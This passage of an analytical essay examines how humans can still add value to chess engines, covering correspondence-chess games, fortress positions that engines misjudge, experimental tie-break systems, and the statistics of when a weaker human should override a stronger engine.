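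In several of Edwards's games with Black in the 32nd final, his opponents chose the kind of line he avoids, and he was content to let the engine find the draw. Against Michel Lecroq he played 14...f4, which AlphaZero had suggested during the 2018 world championship match between Magnus Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana. His opening preparation thus relied partly on a program's idea, which he then tested at length.

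### Finding moves the engine had missed

The clearest evidence for a human contribution comes from positions in which Edwards found a better move than the engines of the time. One arose after Black's 20th move in his game against the higher-rated Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. Vassilios Kotronias had discussed the position in a 2014 book, where the only continuation he gave for White was castling, which leads to an endgame with an extra pawn. Engines also favoured castling. But the endgame was a draw, because each side would have a queen and one bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours, and Black could block White's progress on the dark squares.

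Edwards played 21.Rb5 instead, moving his rook to b5. This led to an endgame with rooks in place of the queens. The bishops were still on opposite colours, but this endgame was winning, and he won it on move 77. He writes that the result was beyond the engines' horizon, meaning too many moves ahead for their search to find. A person who knew which endgames were winnable could choose between the two without calculating to the end.

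His 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, was decided by a tactical idea instead. On move 12 Edwards moved his bishop to d3. Engines rejected this because Black could reply with a series of natural moves that trapped a white knight. But White could then sacrifice the bishop on h7, next to the black king, and win by force. According to Edwards, the engines kept rejecting the move for days. When he entered the moves leading up to the sacrifice and restarted the search from there, they confirmed that White was winning, but only at very high search depth.

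The engines had probably neglected the line because it looked bad early on, just as Günes's engines seem to have neglected the rook sacrifice in the 2014 Freestyle Battle. Edwards had written a book about the bishop sacrifice on h7, so he had good reason to look for it in a line that seemed to lose a piece. He had prepared the move before the game began. Lobanov often played this variation, but his computer had never found the danger. A month after the game ended, Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

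Directing an engine is usually less dramatic than this. Morrow plays out the engine's suggested plan for a number of moves, assesses the resulting position, then goes back and has the engine examine moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He sorts the candidate moves by piece in a file so that he looks at every kind of move. He does not always play the move with the highest evaluation. He believes that a player could reach a fairly decent rating by copying the engine, but could not reach the top.

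Edwards used a similar method in a 2014 semi-final against Trygve Hagen. In the position they reached, White usually castles on either side or leaves the king in the centre. Edwards instead brought a rook up the board and moved his king across without castling. The engines rated this plan well only when he had them analyse positions from much later in the line. In his account, the person supplies the idea and uses the computer to test it.

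Better hardware could explain some of these results, but the evidence is mixed. Edwards owned two servers that together examined nearly 100 million positions per second. He blames the Russian team's poor result in a Correspondence Chess Olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from powerful computers. Yet Morrow was ninth in the United States in 2018 with a computer he had used since 2008, and three of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title were Russian. Hardware may matter less when almost every game is a draw.

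### The Osipov game

Edwards considers his 119-move game against Sergey Osipov the most important he played in the 32nd final. It is his best example of long-term planning. He chose a rare variation of the Vienna Game because Osipov had played it inaccurately before, and because it would give him a fixed pawn structure in which he could manoeuvre for a long time.

By move 21 the pawns had largely locked together, and the engine gave more than ten different moves the same evaluation. Edwards ran it for five days or more on each move and still got no guidance about which to choose. So he planned to induce Black to push the pawn on the left edge of the board to a4, then force the neighbouring pawn forward from b6 to b3. With the pawns fixed there, he could line up his rooks on the other side of the board and break through.

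The first step took until move 29. The second was much harder and took until move 71, when Black pushed the pawn to b5. By then, 37 moves had passed without a pawn move or a capture. The fifty-move rule allows a player to claim a draw when each side has made 50 such moves in a row. Black's push reset the count, but Edwards calculated that forcing the pawn to b4 would take more than 50 further moves. Instead, he exchanged one pair of pawns and then advanced his d-pawn to d5, where another pawn protected it. He kept an edge but could not win.

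The engine was clearly little help in choosing between the moves, and Edwards's plan gave him a reason to prefer some of them. It is less clear that his moves were better than the alternatives. He never got to test the last two steps, and a plan that needs too many quiet moves does not win under the fifty-move rule. The engine may have been right to rate the moves equally. But when it rates a dozen moves the same, a person with any useful idea about the position risks very little by following that idea instead of the engine's first choice.

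### After neural networks

In his magazine article, Edwards argues that a person who understands the machine can still overcome it. He is less optimistic in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, where he presents his wins over Cruzado Dueñas and Lobanov as products of an earlier period, when he could still beat opponents by doing more research than they did. He thinks the new neural-network engines have removed most of those opportunities. Long manoeuvres in fixed structures, as in the Osipov game, may be the main remaining hope of winning.

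The dates of his games support this gloomier view. He beat Hagen, Haugen, Cruzado Dueñas and Lobanov before neural networks transformed the engines. His main example since then, the game against Osipov, was a draw.

Other tools have also narrowed the opportunities. Large game databases are easy to assemble, and one online database gives evaluations for every opening move. Most players can afford a powerful computer. Champions could once finish far ahead of the field. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship in 1968 with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of second place, whereas Edwards finished the 32nd with two more wins than losses.

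In 2018, Morrow predicted that within 25 years a player with a good collection of games and the strongest engine could avoid all losses by choosing safe openings. The players in the 33rd final had almost reached that point four to seven years later.

### How much can draws hide?

Despite all these draws, people may still contribute by choosing between sound moves. In his 2023 forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Jouni Uski remarked that draws were no surprise with 17 versions of Stockfish playing. Uri Blass replied that he would not be surprised if there were only one win, caused by someone miscopying an engine's move. But he believed that players checked their moves with Stockfish and sometimes passed over its first choice for another move that it did not rate as a mistake.

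If Blass is right, people still influence the moves but rarely the results. In a drawn position, a move that sets the opponent harder problems is better in practice, but it changes the result only if the opponent eventually makes a losing mistake, which a player with a strong engine and several days to think seldom does. Draws can also hide bad decisions to override the engine, because a player who often picks slightly worse moves than the engine may still draw every game.

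Edwards's older games show that results can be a poor guide to the quality of moves. He recently analysed the games with neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Future engines may also find errors in today's draws.

A calculation shows how hard it is to detect a small difference in strength. Suppose that the better of two players wins 3% of their games, loses 2% and draws 95%. This player averages 0.505 points per game, or 0.005 more than an equal player would score. On the Elo scale that is an advantage of about 3.5 points. If w is the share of wins and l the share of losses, then the variance of the score in a single game is

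[(w + l) − (w − l)²] / 4

With these numbers, the variance is (0.05 − 0.0001)/4, or about 0.0125, and the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.112. After n games, the standard error of the average score is 0.112/√n. A common rule of thumb is to accept a difference as real if it is at least two standard errors, which requires

0.005 = 2 × 0.112/√n

This gives √n ≈ 45, or about 2,000 games. A player in a 17-player final plays 16 games, so playing 2,000 would take 125 finals, and each of the last two completed finals took more than two years. Even with that many games, luck would hide the difference about half the time.

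The same 3-to-2 ratio of wins to losses would be much easier to detect if there were fewer draws. If 75% of games were drawn, roughly the rate in the 24th final, with 15% won and 10% lost, about 400 games would be enough.

However, the draws limit how large the differences between these players can be. The players in the 33rd final drew all 126 games they completed, so the underlying rate of decisive games was probably below about 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the better player won every decisive game, their average score would be only 51.2%, an advantage of about 8 Elo points. Some individual pairs could differ by more. If every player added the same amount to their engine, we could not detect it from these games.

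### New scoring and unbalanced openings

The ICCF and its members have started experimenting with ways to separate players who draw all their games. One is the prediction criterion, a tie-break in the ICCF (2025) rules. A player predicts the opponent's next move and attaches a reply to it, and gets a point if the opponent plays the predicted move. The points count only between two specified move numbers. The player with more of these points wins the prediction for that game, and Black wins it if the totals are equal. These wins help rank players who are tied on ordinary points. The German correspondence federation's news page, BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband*, lists an open tournament using the system, the Janko Bohak Memorial, in October 2025.

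This rewards understanding an opponent, which Edwards and Morrow say is part of what they contribute. But the easiest opponent to predict is one who always plays Stockfish's first choice, and Stockfish can predict those moves without human help.

Another approach is to grade the draws. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a test of a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist. A win scores 5–0. A draw scores 2–2 if material is equal or the game ends before move 31, and otherwise 3–1 in favour of the player with more material. These points only break ties. The test tournament, with 13 strong players and 78 games, was due to start on 15 November 2025, and Nickel expected to wait months for the first results. A Chessgames.com profile, *Arno Nickel* (2017), mentions his earlier proposal to give three-quarters of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent,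 leaving them with no legal move.

Rutar expects his system to discourage White from choosing lifeless openings, because an equal draw would count as a success for Black. One reader objected that extra material does not always mean better winning chances, and that players would stop making sacrifices. The objection is serious for anyone using the scores to measure human judgment, because a player who correctly gives up a pawn for an active position and then draws could lose 3–1. The new scores would separate more players, but partly by how well they collect material.

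The most promising experiment starts games from openings in which one side already has an advantage. The ICCF and TCEC, the engine championship, joined in a trial of this format in 2025. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, explained that players would have to convert better positions and defend worse ones. The trial has two sections of seven players and is unrated, but the ICCF hopes the format might eventually count towards titles. In the forum thread Uski (2025), *ICCF tries to value draws*, Harvey Williamson, one of the entrants, welcomed a tournament in which "99% of the games will not be draws".

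Fewer draws would not necessarily mean that skill mattered again. Each pair of players meets twice, and if they take turns with the better side of a winning opening, each will win once and the match will be tied, just as it would be after two draws. The useful openings are those on the border between a win and a draw, where one player might convert the advantage and the other might not. The trial's organisers should therefore count how many of these two-game matches have a winner.

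Even an uneven result would need further work to interpret, since the winner might have had a faster computer. The table in ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* listed all 42 games as still in progress. The section started in September 2025, and each player has 50 days for every ten moves, so a 40-move game can last more than a year.

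## Where do engines still misjudge positions, and can a person tell?

A person can improve an engine's choice of move only where the engine would otherwise choose badly. In many of the positions that supposedly defeat computers, the engine still chooses a good move. It makes an evaluation error, such as reporting that Black is winning when the game should be drawn, but it makes a move error only if it also plays a move that throws away a win or a draw. An engine can evaluate a position badly and still play well because it only has to rank the moves correctly. Suppose three moves draw and a fourth loses. An engine that scores the first three at −28 and the fourth at −35 is wrong about who is winning, but it still avoids the losing move.

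### The Penrose position

The best-known example is a position that the mathematician Roger Penrose published in March 2017 to show a difference between human and computer thinking. White is to move and has a king and four pawns. Black has a king, a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns.

A person can see with almost no calculation that this position is a draw. Black's king, queen and rooks are jammed together on the left side of the board among pawns that cannot advance, so Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which are on light squares, or check White's king if it stays on light squares. White can therefore draw by moving only the king. Two of White's pawns could capture a rook, but either capture would let Black's queen out.

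Engines, however, scored the position as lost for White, even when they chose moves that draw. In zenpawn's *Penrose Puzzle*, a forum thread from the same month, Dann Corbit posted one engine's output at every search depth. At depth 1 it chose to capture a rook, which loses. From depth 2 onwards it always chose a king move, and all four legal king moves draw. But its score was −27.98 at both depth 17 and depth 63, which it reached after 11 minutes and 592 million positions. Corbit concluded that every strong engine would misjudge the position but still draw the game. Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, and Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, also reported that engines defended White's side perfectly while scoring it as lost.

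The position is a draw however many bishops Black has, but the number affects the engine's evaluation. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried variants of the position on a browser version of Stockfish, which evaluated it as a draw with one black bishop but not with two. They suggested that engines go wrong once the material advantage passes some threshold. Extra bishops also give Black more ways to shuffle without repeating a position, which probably makes the draw harder to find by search.

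Current versions may do better. Stockfish's developers wrote in the version 18 announcement that a refined search evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than before. The search now adjusts the network's evaluations using patterns it finds as it runs, so repeated failure to make progress can lower a score. The announcement gives no score for the Penrose position, but a person would have nothing to correct there even if the score were still −28.

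### Why search produces these errors

Search normally corrects the network's mistakes by looking further ahead. If the network overrates a position in which a rook is about to be lost, searching a few more half-moves reveals the loss. Searching deeper doesn't help in a fortress, because the attacker still has the extra material 10, 30 or 50 half-moves later. The network therefore gives every final position a large advantage, and minimax carries that score back to the current position.

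The search can find the draw through the repetition or fifty-move rule. But a fifty-move draw may be 100 half-moves away, and the attacker can postpone it by giving up a pawn or a piece. If the search doesn't reach the draw, the network has to recognise that the attacker cannot break through.

Locked pawns cause similar trouble even when neither side has a fortress. They leave many harmless moves and few that change anything, so the engine has little basis for choosing among its moves. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka's bad evaluation led it to press too hard and lose. Current engines still sometimes struggle to search such positions. In *a bug in stockfish?*, a forum thread about a rook facing a wall of pawns, one user's engine reported 0.00 within 14 seconds. Uri Blass ran a May 2025 build of Stockfish on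 the same position, and it went more than 40 minutes without producing a deeper result.

Engines can misjudge long plans because their search stops too early. Before a 2004 world championship game, Vladimir Kramnik's engine evaluated a line he had prepared as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let an engine run for longer and found that his own attack came first. More computing time has fixed many such errors, but some plans are still very long. In a 1916 study by Troitsky, White has five bishops, all on dark squares, and can win only by driving the black king into a corner and forcing Black's last pawn to block its escape. Zahavy and colleagues include this study among the positions that engines miss. The position has eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover.

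Engines also do badly in positions unlike those they trained on. A program that learns by playing itself rarely reaches positions with a queen trapped behind its own rooks. Zahavy and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining a small version of AlphaZero, starting half of its practice games from puzzle positions without giving it the solutions. Its success rate on 53 Penrose-type positions rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. The real improvement may be smaller, since the paper elsewhere reports about 41% for a similar AlphaZero on the same positions.

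However, the program had not learned a general idea of a fortress. It got 88% right when the researchers trained it on some variants and tested it on others, but only 12% right on the original Penrose position and its variants when they left all of those out of training. The position is poor evidence for Penrose's claim that human thought is not entirely algorithmic, because an ordinary learning program could master it with relevant practice.

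### When a bad evaluation costs half a point

Friedel offers a better test than Penrose's. In it, White is far behind in material and can draw only by sacrificing a bishop with 1.Ba4+. After Black captures it, White pushes five pawns, the first four with check, until the whole board is locked. Engines in 2017 chose a different first move and lost. A person who knew the idea could have drawn by overriding the engine.

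The same thing can happen in real games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Stockfish evaluated a critical position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. Without any search, a network that Monroe and Chalmers trained for Leela gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and a draw a probability of 76.3%.

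In another of the researchers' examples, Leela trapped a rook by advancing a pawn. Stockfish examined hundreds of millions of positions per move, but its evaluation didn't turn negative until several moves later, and it lost. When the researchers removed a white pawn so that the trap no longer worked, their network's probability for the pawn move fell from 37% to about 5%. The network had apparently learned what made the trap work, rather than just a general preference for the move.

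*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports a more recent case, from April 2025. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen, closed every route by which White's queen and rooks could enter, and drew after 132 moves. McShane, an English grandmaster, writes that "humans can readily perceive" the fortress. But to help Stockfish, a human partner would have had to foresee the sacrifice and find a better move for White beforehand, and McShane doesn't suggest one. Leela could also have given the warning in both fortress games.

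### How often do engines fail?

Zahavy and colleagues tested Stockfish 15 and Crystal, a relative of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses, on several sets of hard positions. The figures below are the percentages each engine solved with two minutes and with 20 minutes per move.

| Test set | Positions | Stockfish 15, 2 min | Stockfish 15, 20 min | Crystal, 2 min | Crystal, 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
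| Challenge | 15 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Penrose | 53 | 42.3 | 56.6 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 79.6 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| Lichess | 560 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

The Penrose set tests only an engine's evaluation of a position. An engine passes if its score, converted to a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, is within 0.25 of the correct value. Stockfish's 43% failure rate on it therefore doesn't show how often it would have played a bad move. The Challenge set tests moves and requires the right one at every step, but it contains only 15 puzzles, which the researchers chose because they were hard for engines.

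Stockfish 15 had failed all 560 puzzles in the Lichess set when limited to 10,000 positions, but it solved nearly all of them when given 20 minutes. The solutions had been checked with Stockfish, so the set could not reveal errors that Stockfish never corrects. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents newer, computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line, probably because the boards are crowded and offer many lines to check. A person can help in such positions by letting the engine run longer, even without knowing the answer.

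Tablebases allow an exact count of move errors in small endgames. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) generated millions of positions with three to five pieces and let each engine's network choose a move without search. Stockfish 15.1 failed to preserve the result in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. For Leela, the figures were 1.32% and 1.07%. A search of just 400 positions removed most of these mistakes in the four endgames where the researchers tried it. Both engines were set to a rating of 2850, well below Stockfish's full strength.

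Some of Stockfish's errors would have surprised a beginner. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of its mistakes came when White was already attacking the pawn. But it made mistakes in only 0.26% of the winning positions of this type, and in a real game it could look up the right move in a tablebase.

These figures come from Stockfish 15, four major versions ago, and nobody appears to have published the same tests for Stockfish 18 or 19. They also don't measure how often such positions arise in play. Some of the Penrose positions have more bishops than any normal game would produce. Miguel Illescas, a Spanish grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, told Friedel that programmers might have ignored fortresses because they were so unlikely to occur. However, game results may not reveal some of the failures, because an engine that heads into a fortress when it had a win only draws, and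 most games between top engines are drawn anyway.

### A team of AlphaZero players

Engines have different weaknesses. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) compared Stockfish and Leela on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous endgame study from the 1970s, and Stockfish did better. Leela, however, judged the fortresses above more accurately. Early centaurs could exploit such differences by deciding which engine to trust. Zahavy and colleagues automated a version of this choice with a team of ten AlphaZero players.

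All ten players share one neural network, and an extra input tells it which player to be. Nine of them earn a reward for playing differently from their teammates as well as for winning. The program records where each player's pieces tend to stand and measures the distance d to the most similar teammate. It then multiplies the reward for being different by

1 − (d/d₀)³

where d₀ is the desired distance. At half that distance the multiplier is 0.875, so the player gains by moving away from its teammate's style. At d₀ it is zero, and beyond d₀ it is negative, which discourages players from becoming so unusual that they play badly. The tenth player, called player 0, only tries to win.

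Each player searches the position separately, and a fixed rule picks the player whose move is used. The simplest rule picks the player with the highest evaluation, but that favours players that overrate the position. The researchers mostly used a rule that picks the most cautious player among those whose evaluations are close to the highest. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. Its last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it, which is the best score any rule could achieve.

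| Test set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's choice | Any player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The team did better than ordinary AlphaZero on all four sets, but not always because it could choose among players. On the Penrose and Challenge sets, player 0 did as well alone, so the gain came from training alongside varied teammates. Choosing helped most on the Hard Talkchess set, where it added nine percentage points. Even there, the rule for choosing missed about one puzzle in 15 that some player had solved. A person who could tell which player was right could have improved on the rule's choices, but the researchers did not test whether anyone could tell.

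The team also played AlphaZero from 74 openings, most of them lopsided, with about a tenth of a second per move. Player 0 was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and choosing among players raised the advantage to 50. The program picked one player for each opening, based on that player's results in other games from the same opening, and did not switch players during a game. This is closer to a team captain assigning players to the openings they play best than to a centaur comparing engines during a game.

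Tyler Cowen drew a broad conclusion from this work in February 2024, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*. He recalled that the human in a centaur had mostly decided which program to follow when programs disagreed, until engines became so strong that this stopped making sense. He wrote that the choice mattered again now that engines differed, but a program was making it. The puzzle results support him. However, the program chose among versions of AlphaZero, not between AlphaZero and Stockfish, and nobody compared it with a human chooser.

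Since then, Stockfish's developers have continued to train it on Leela's evaluations. This helps Stockfish where Leela's evaluations are more accurate, but it could also pass on Leela's mistakes. A person who checks one engine against the other should therefore trust their agreement less than a centaur could in 2017.

### Can a person tell?

A large advantage that never changes is a useful warning sign. Illescas proposed that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and it stays stable. The output for the Penrose position fits this well, because the score did not change for 46 layers of search. A person can then look for squares where the attacking pieces might enter and for pawn moves that might open the position.

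Playing out the engine's line on the board can also expose the error. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes players who found a fortress ten moves into a line an engine recommended. When they entered the moves one by one, the engine's evaluation soon fell to a draw. Edwards used the same technique in correspondence chess to get engines to find wins. The post also claims that Leela does no better than other engines in such positions, but the games above contradict this, at least for its newer networks.

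People can be wrong about fortresses too. In 2006 Illescas composed a study in which White was supposed to draw by building one. He later found that Black could bring a rook to White's back rank and keep winning chances, so he had to change the position. In a 1970 game, Laszlo Hazai was losing and offered his queen for a knight. Arshak Petrosian could have won by waiting, but he took the queen, which let Hazai seal the board and draw. Many engines make the same mistake. One of the Challenge puzzles is known as one that grandmasters as well as engines have failed to solve.

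Small changes to a position can change its correct evaluation. In one of the DeepMind variants, a white knight stops Black from holding a fortress, and White can win by capturing pawns on the other side of the board. The browser version of Stockfish evaluated this position as a draw. Someone who had learned that locked positions are draws would probably have made the same mistake.

Programs can also look for warning signs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether engines' evaluations obeyed logical rules, for example that mirror images of a position without castling rights should get the same score. Leela's evaluations sometimes broke these rules in tests where it examined only 400 positions per move. Such checks can reveal that an evaluation is wrong even when nobody knows the right one. Crystal's fortress detection can improve the evaluation itself. Crystal's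 accuracy on the Penrose set was 12 percentage points higher than Stockfish 15's with two minutes per move, but only two points higher with 20 minutes.

### The exceptions Zipproth found in 2017

In the 2017 forum discussion by Anderson and colleagues, Thomas Zipproth said that for about a year and a half he had been able to resolve every difficult opening position by adding lost games and critical lines to his opening book, Cerebellum, and calculating further. The exceptions were very closed positions, fortresses and some endgames that engines evaluated wrongly. He said these came up too rarely to matter much.

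His list still looks right, but each item on it probably covers fewer positions now. Endgames with up to seven pieces are solved, and neural networks have improved engines' evaluation of many others. Engines probably also make fewer ordinary positional mistakes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) re-examined a move that Stockfish 8 had played in a loss to AlphaZero. Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, put the resulting disadvantage at only 0.25, whereas Stockfish 14 put it at 1.12.

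Fortresses are the engine weakness that has lasted longest, as the April 2025 game shows. That game was played before Stockfish 18, so it cannot show how much the latest changes have helped. A person who wants to correct a current engine should still look at blocked positions first, but should check whether the engine's move is actually wrong before correcting it.

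## When can a weaker player improve a stronger one's choices?

A player who suspects that an engine has misjudged a position must still decide whether to override it. A player weaker than the engine can be right to do so but needs stronger evidence, and a short calculation shows how much stronger.

### The override condition

Suppose the human and the engine want to play different moves. Let p be the probability that the human's move is better. If it is, playing it gains G, measured in expected points for the game. If the engine's move is better, overriding it costs L. On average, overriding gains

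pG − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the human has to be right more than half the time. Many disagreements don't affect the result because both moves lead to a draw, so p covers only those in which one move is better. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, use an equivalent rule for investments. A successful project pays one unit, and a person should invest only if the probability of success is at least equal to the cost, which corresponds to L/(G + L).

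The possible gain and loss are often unequal. In an invented example, the engine's move leads to an almost certain loss, worth 0.05 points on average. The human's idea draws if it works and loses if it doesn't. The gain G is 0.45 and the loss L is 0.05, so the idea needs only a 10% chance of working. In another invented position, the engine's move is worth 0.9 points, and the human's move wins for certain if it works but only draws if it doesn't. G is 0.1 and L is 0.4, so the human needs to be 80% sure.

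Overriding an engine therefore risks the least in bad positions, provided that they really are bad. In the Penrose position, a person who trusted the engine's losing score and played a different move from the engine's could have lost a drawn game.

The next numbers are also invented. A player disagrees with an engine in 10,000 positions where the choice matters and is right in 3 out of every 100. G and L are equal. Overriding every time would produce 300 good overrides and 9,700 bad ones, so the player needs a warning sign that picks out the good ones, such as an evaluation that stays the same through many layers of search. Before the player sees the sign, the odds that the human move is better are 3 to 97. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the sign is to appear when the human is right as when the engine is right.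 The odds become better than even only if

(3/97) × likelihood ratio > 1

so the sign must be more than 32 times as likely when the human is right.

| Policy | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always override | 300 | 9,700 | −9,400 |
| Never override | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Override on a sign seen in 60% of cases when the human is right and 3% when the engine is (ratio 20) | 180 | 291 | −111 |
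| Override on a sign seen in 60% and 1% of those cases (ratio 60) | 180 | 97 | +83 |

A player who acted on a sign with a ratio of 20 would make the engine's choices worse here, even though that ratio would normally count as strong evidence.

The example also shows why average strength alone doesn't determine who can improve the engine's choices. A grandmaster who is right in 10 disagreements out of 100 is a much better judge than this player and needs a sign with a ratio of only 9. Without such a sign, though, the grandmaster can do no better than accept every engine move, which adds nothing, so the weaker player with the sign in the last row is the more useful partner. Strength determines how good the sign has to be, but a player without a good enough sign can't improve on the engine unless they are right in more than half of the disagreements.

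Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, measured the value of timing in games between engines. One engine played an equally strong opponent with White and scored 0.51 points per game. When a much stronger engine replaced up to five of its moves at random moments, its score rose to 0.585. When the helper replaced only one move, but waited until the change was expected to gain about a fifth of a point, the score rose to 0.656. The helper had little trouble recognising a good moment because it was the stronger player. A human helping Stockfish has to recognise such moments despite being the weaker player.

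### Votes between unequal partners

If the partners disagree, they could put the matter to a weighted vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) discusses the best weights, which Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982. They assumed independent judges with a known, fixed probability p of being right. Each judge's vote should then have the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. It takes six weaker judges, all in agreement, to outvote the stronger one. In a team of two, the weaker judge's vote never changes the decision.

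This holds only if each judge's reliability is the same in every case. Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe (2013), in *Multi-agent Team Formation*, let reliability vary with the kind of situation. They proved that a team of different agents, deciding by simple vote, can beat a team of copies of the strongest agent only if some agent does better than the strongest in at least one kind of situation. In their smallest example, which has five agents and four situations, the best agents choose correctly in only three situations, but the majority is always right because three of the five agents choose correctly in each one. When they tested voting in the board game Go, a team of different programs played 7% better than a team of copies of Fuego, one of the strongest programs of the time.

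When two players disagree, there is no majority, so somebody has to choose between their moves. In 1985, the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer began testing a weak human in that role. Two chess programs each proposed a move, and Althöfer had to play it if they agreed or pick one of the two if they didn't. He called the arrangement 3-Hirn, or "three-brain". Whittington gives the results in *AEGON NEWS*, an internet post from the 1990s. Althöfer's rating was about 1900 to 1950 throughout.

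| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Games | 3-Hirn's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | 20 | 1720 |
| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | 20 | 2100 |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | 8 | 2250 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | 25 | 2500 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | 6 | 2400 |
| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | 6 | 2550 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | 8 | 2525 |

From 1989 on, both programs were stronger than Althöfer, by as much as 500 points in 1995, yet the team still performed above either program's rating. Whittington puts the gain at 200 to 300 points over the programs' average and warns about the small samples. *Intelligent Game Play by Robots* (Althöfer, 2015) puts it at 200. In a later version, each program listed several moves and Althöfer chose from the two lists. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at shuffle chess, in which the pieces start on different squares.

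A rating based on eight games can easily be wrong by 100 points or more, and the table compares the team with the programs' listed ratings, not with their results against the same opponents. But the gains are all positive, and the rules of 3-Hirn help explain them. Althöfer could play only a move that at least one program proposed, which kept L small. He could intervene only when the programs disagreed, and disagreement between two strong programs suggests that one of them may be wrong.

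### When partners make the same mistakes

Choosing between two partners is useful only if they make mistakes in different positions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied how much two partners' errors need to differ. They had 145 people and five kinds of neural network classify distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. A statistical model then combined the answers and confidence levels of two people, two networks, or one of each.

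The model estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a human and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. A human paired with a network could therefore beat two networks even when the human was less accurate than either of them, but only when the human and the network were fairly close in accuracy. The researchers calculated that too wide a gap would have cancelled the benefit even if their errors had been completely unrelated.

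Their mathematics can be put in a simple form if the human and the machine have equally noisy judgment. Let h and m be the strength of the human's and the machine's signals, meaning how far the right answer stands out above the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. The best possible combination of the two performs like a single judge with signal strength r, where

r² = (h² + m² − 2hmρ) / (1 − ρ²)

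For two equal machines with correlation ρ′, the corresponding figure is

r² = 2m² / (1 + ρ′)

In their theoretical comparison, Steyvers and colleagues used error correlations of 0.33 between a human and a machine and 0.71 between two machines. With those values, adding a human to a machine helps more than adding a second machine only if the human's signal is at least 72% as strong as the machine's. If the human's errors were unrelated to the machine's, 41% would be enough.

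The same formula gives the benefit of adding a human to a single machine:

r² − m² = (h − ρm)² / (1 − ρ²)

The benefit is zero when h = ρm. For example, a human whose signal is half as strong as the machine's, with a correlation of 0.5, adds nothing even when the two signals are combined perfectly. If the human's signal is weaker still, the benefit becomes positive again, but only because the best rule then treats the human's opinion as slight evidence against a move.

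These formulas describe a perfect combiner, which must know how reliable each partner is and can always give a useless opinion zero weight. A person choosing the moves may give such an opinion some weight. Byun and Wilder asked when a person who doesn't know how good an AI adviser is can be sure that using its advice will help. If the adviser's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, the person only needs to know that the advice has at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better adviser or a worse decision-maker, in proportion to the correlation.

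Byun and Wilder found that people and language models made positively correlated errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The same mathematics applies to chess with the roles reversed, since the engine is the better judge and the human is the adviser of uncertain quality.

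Confidence is not a complete solution either. A player may be right in 70% of the positions where they feel 70% sure, but much less often in those where Stockfish disagrees. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows that, without more information about how the partners' predictions are related, no rule for combining them is reliable in every case unless it in effect always follows the same partner. The exception is that a partner who is justifiably certain can safely overrule the other, so a team can give one partner the sole job of catching obvious errors. A player who can prove that a blocked position is a fortress meets this condition, but one who only has a strong feeling about a normal middlegame does not.

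### Choosing between Maia and Leela

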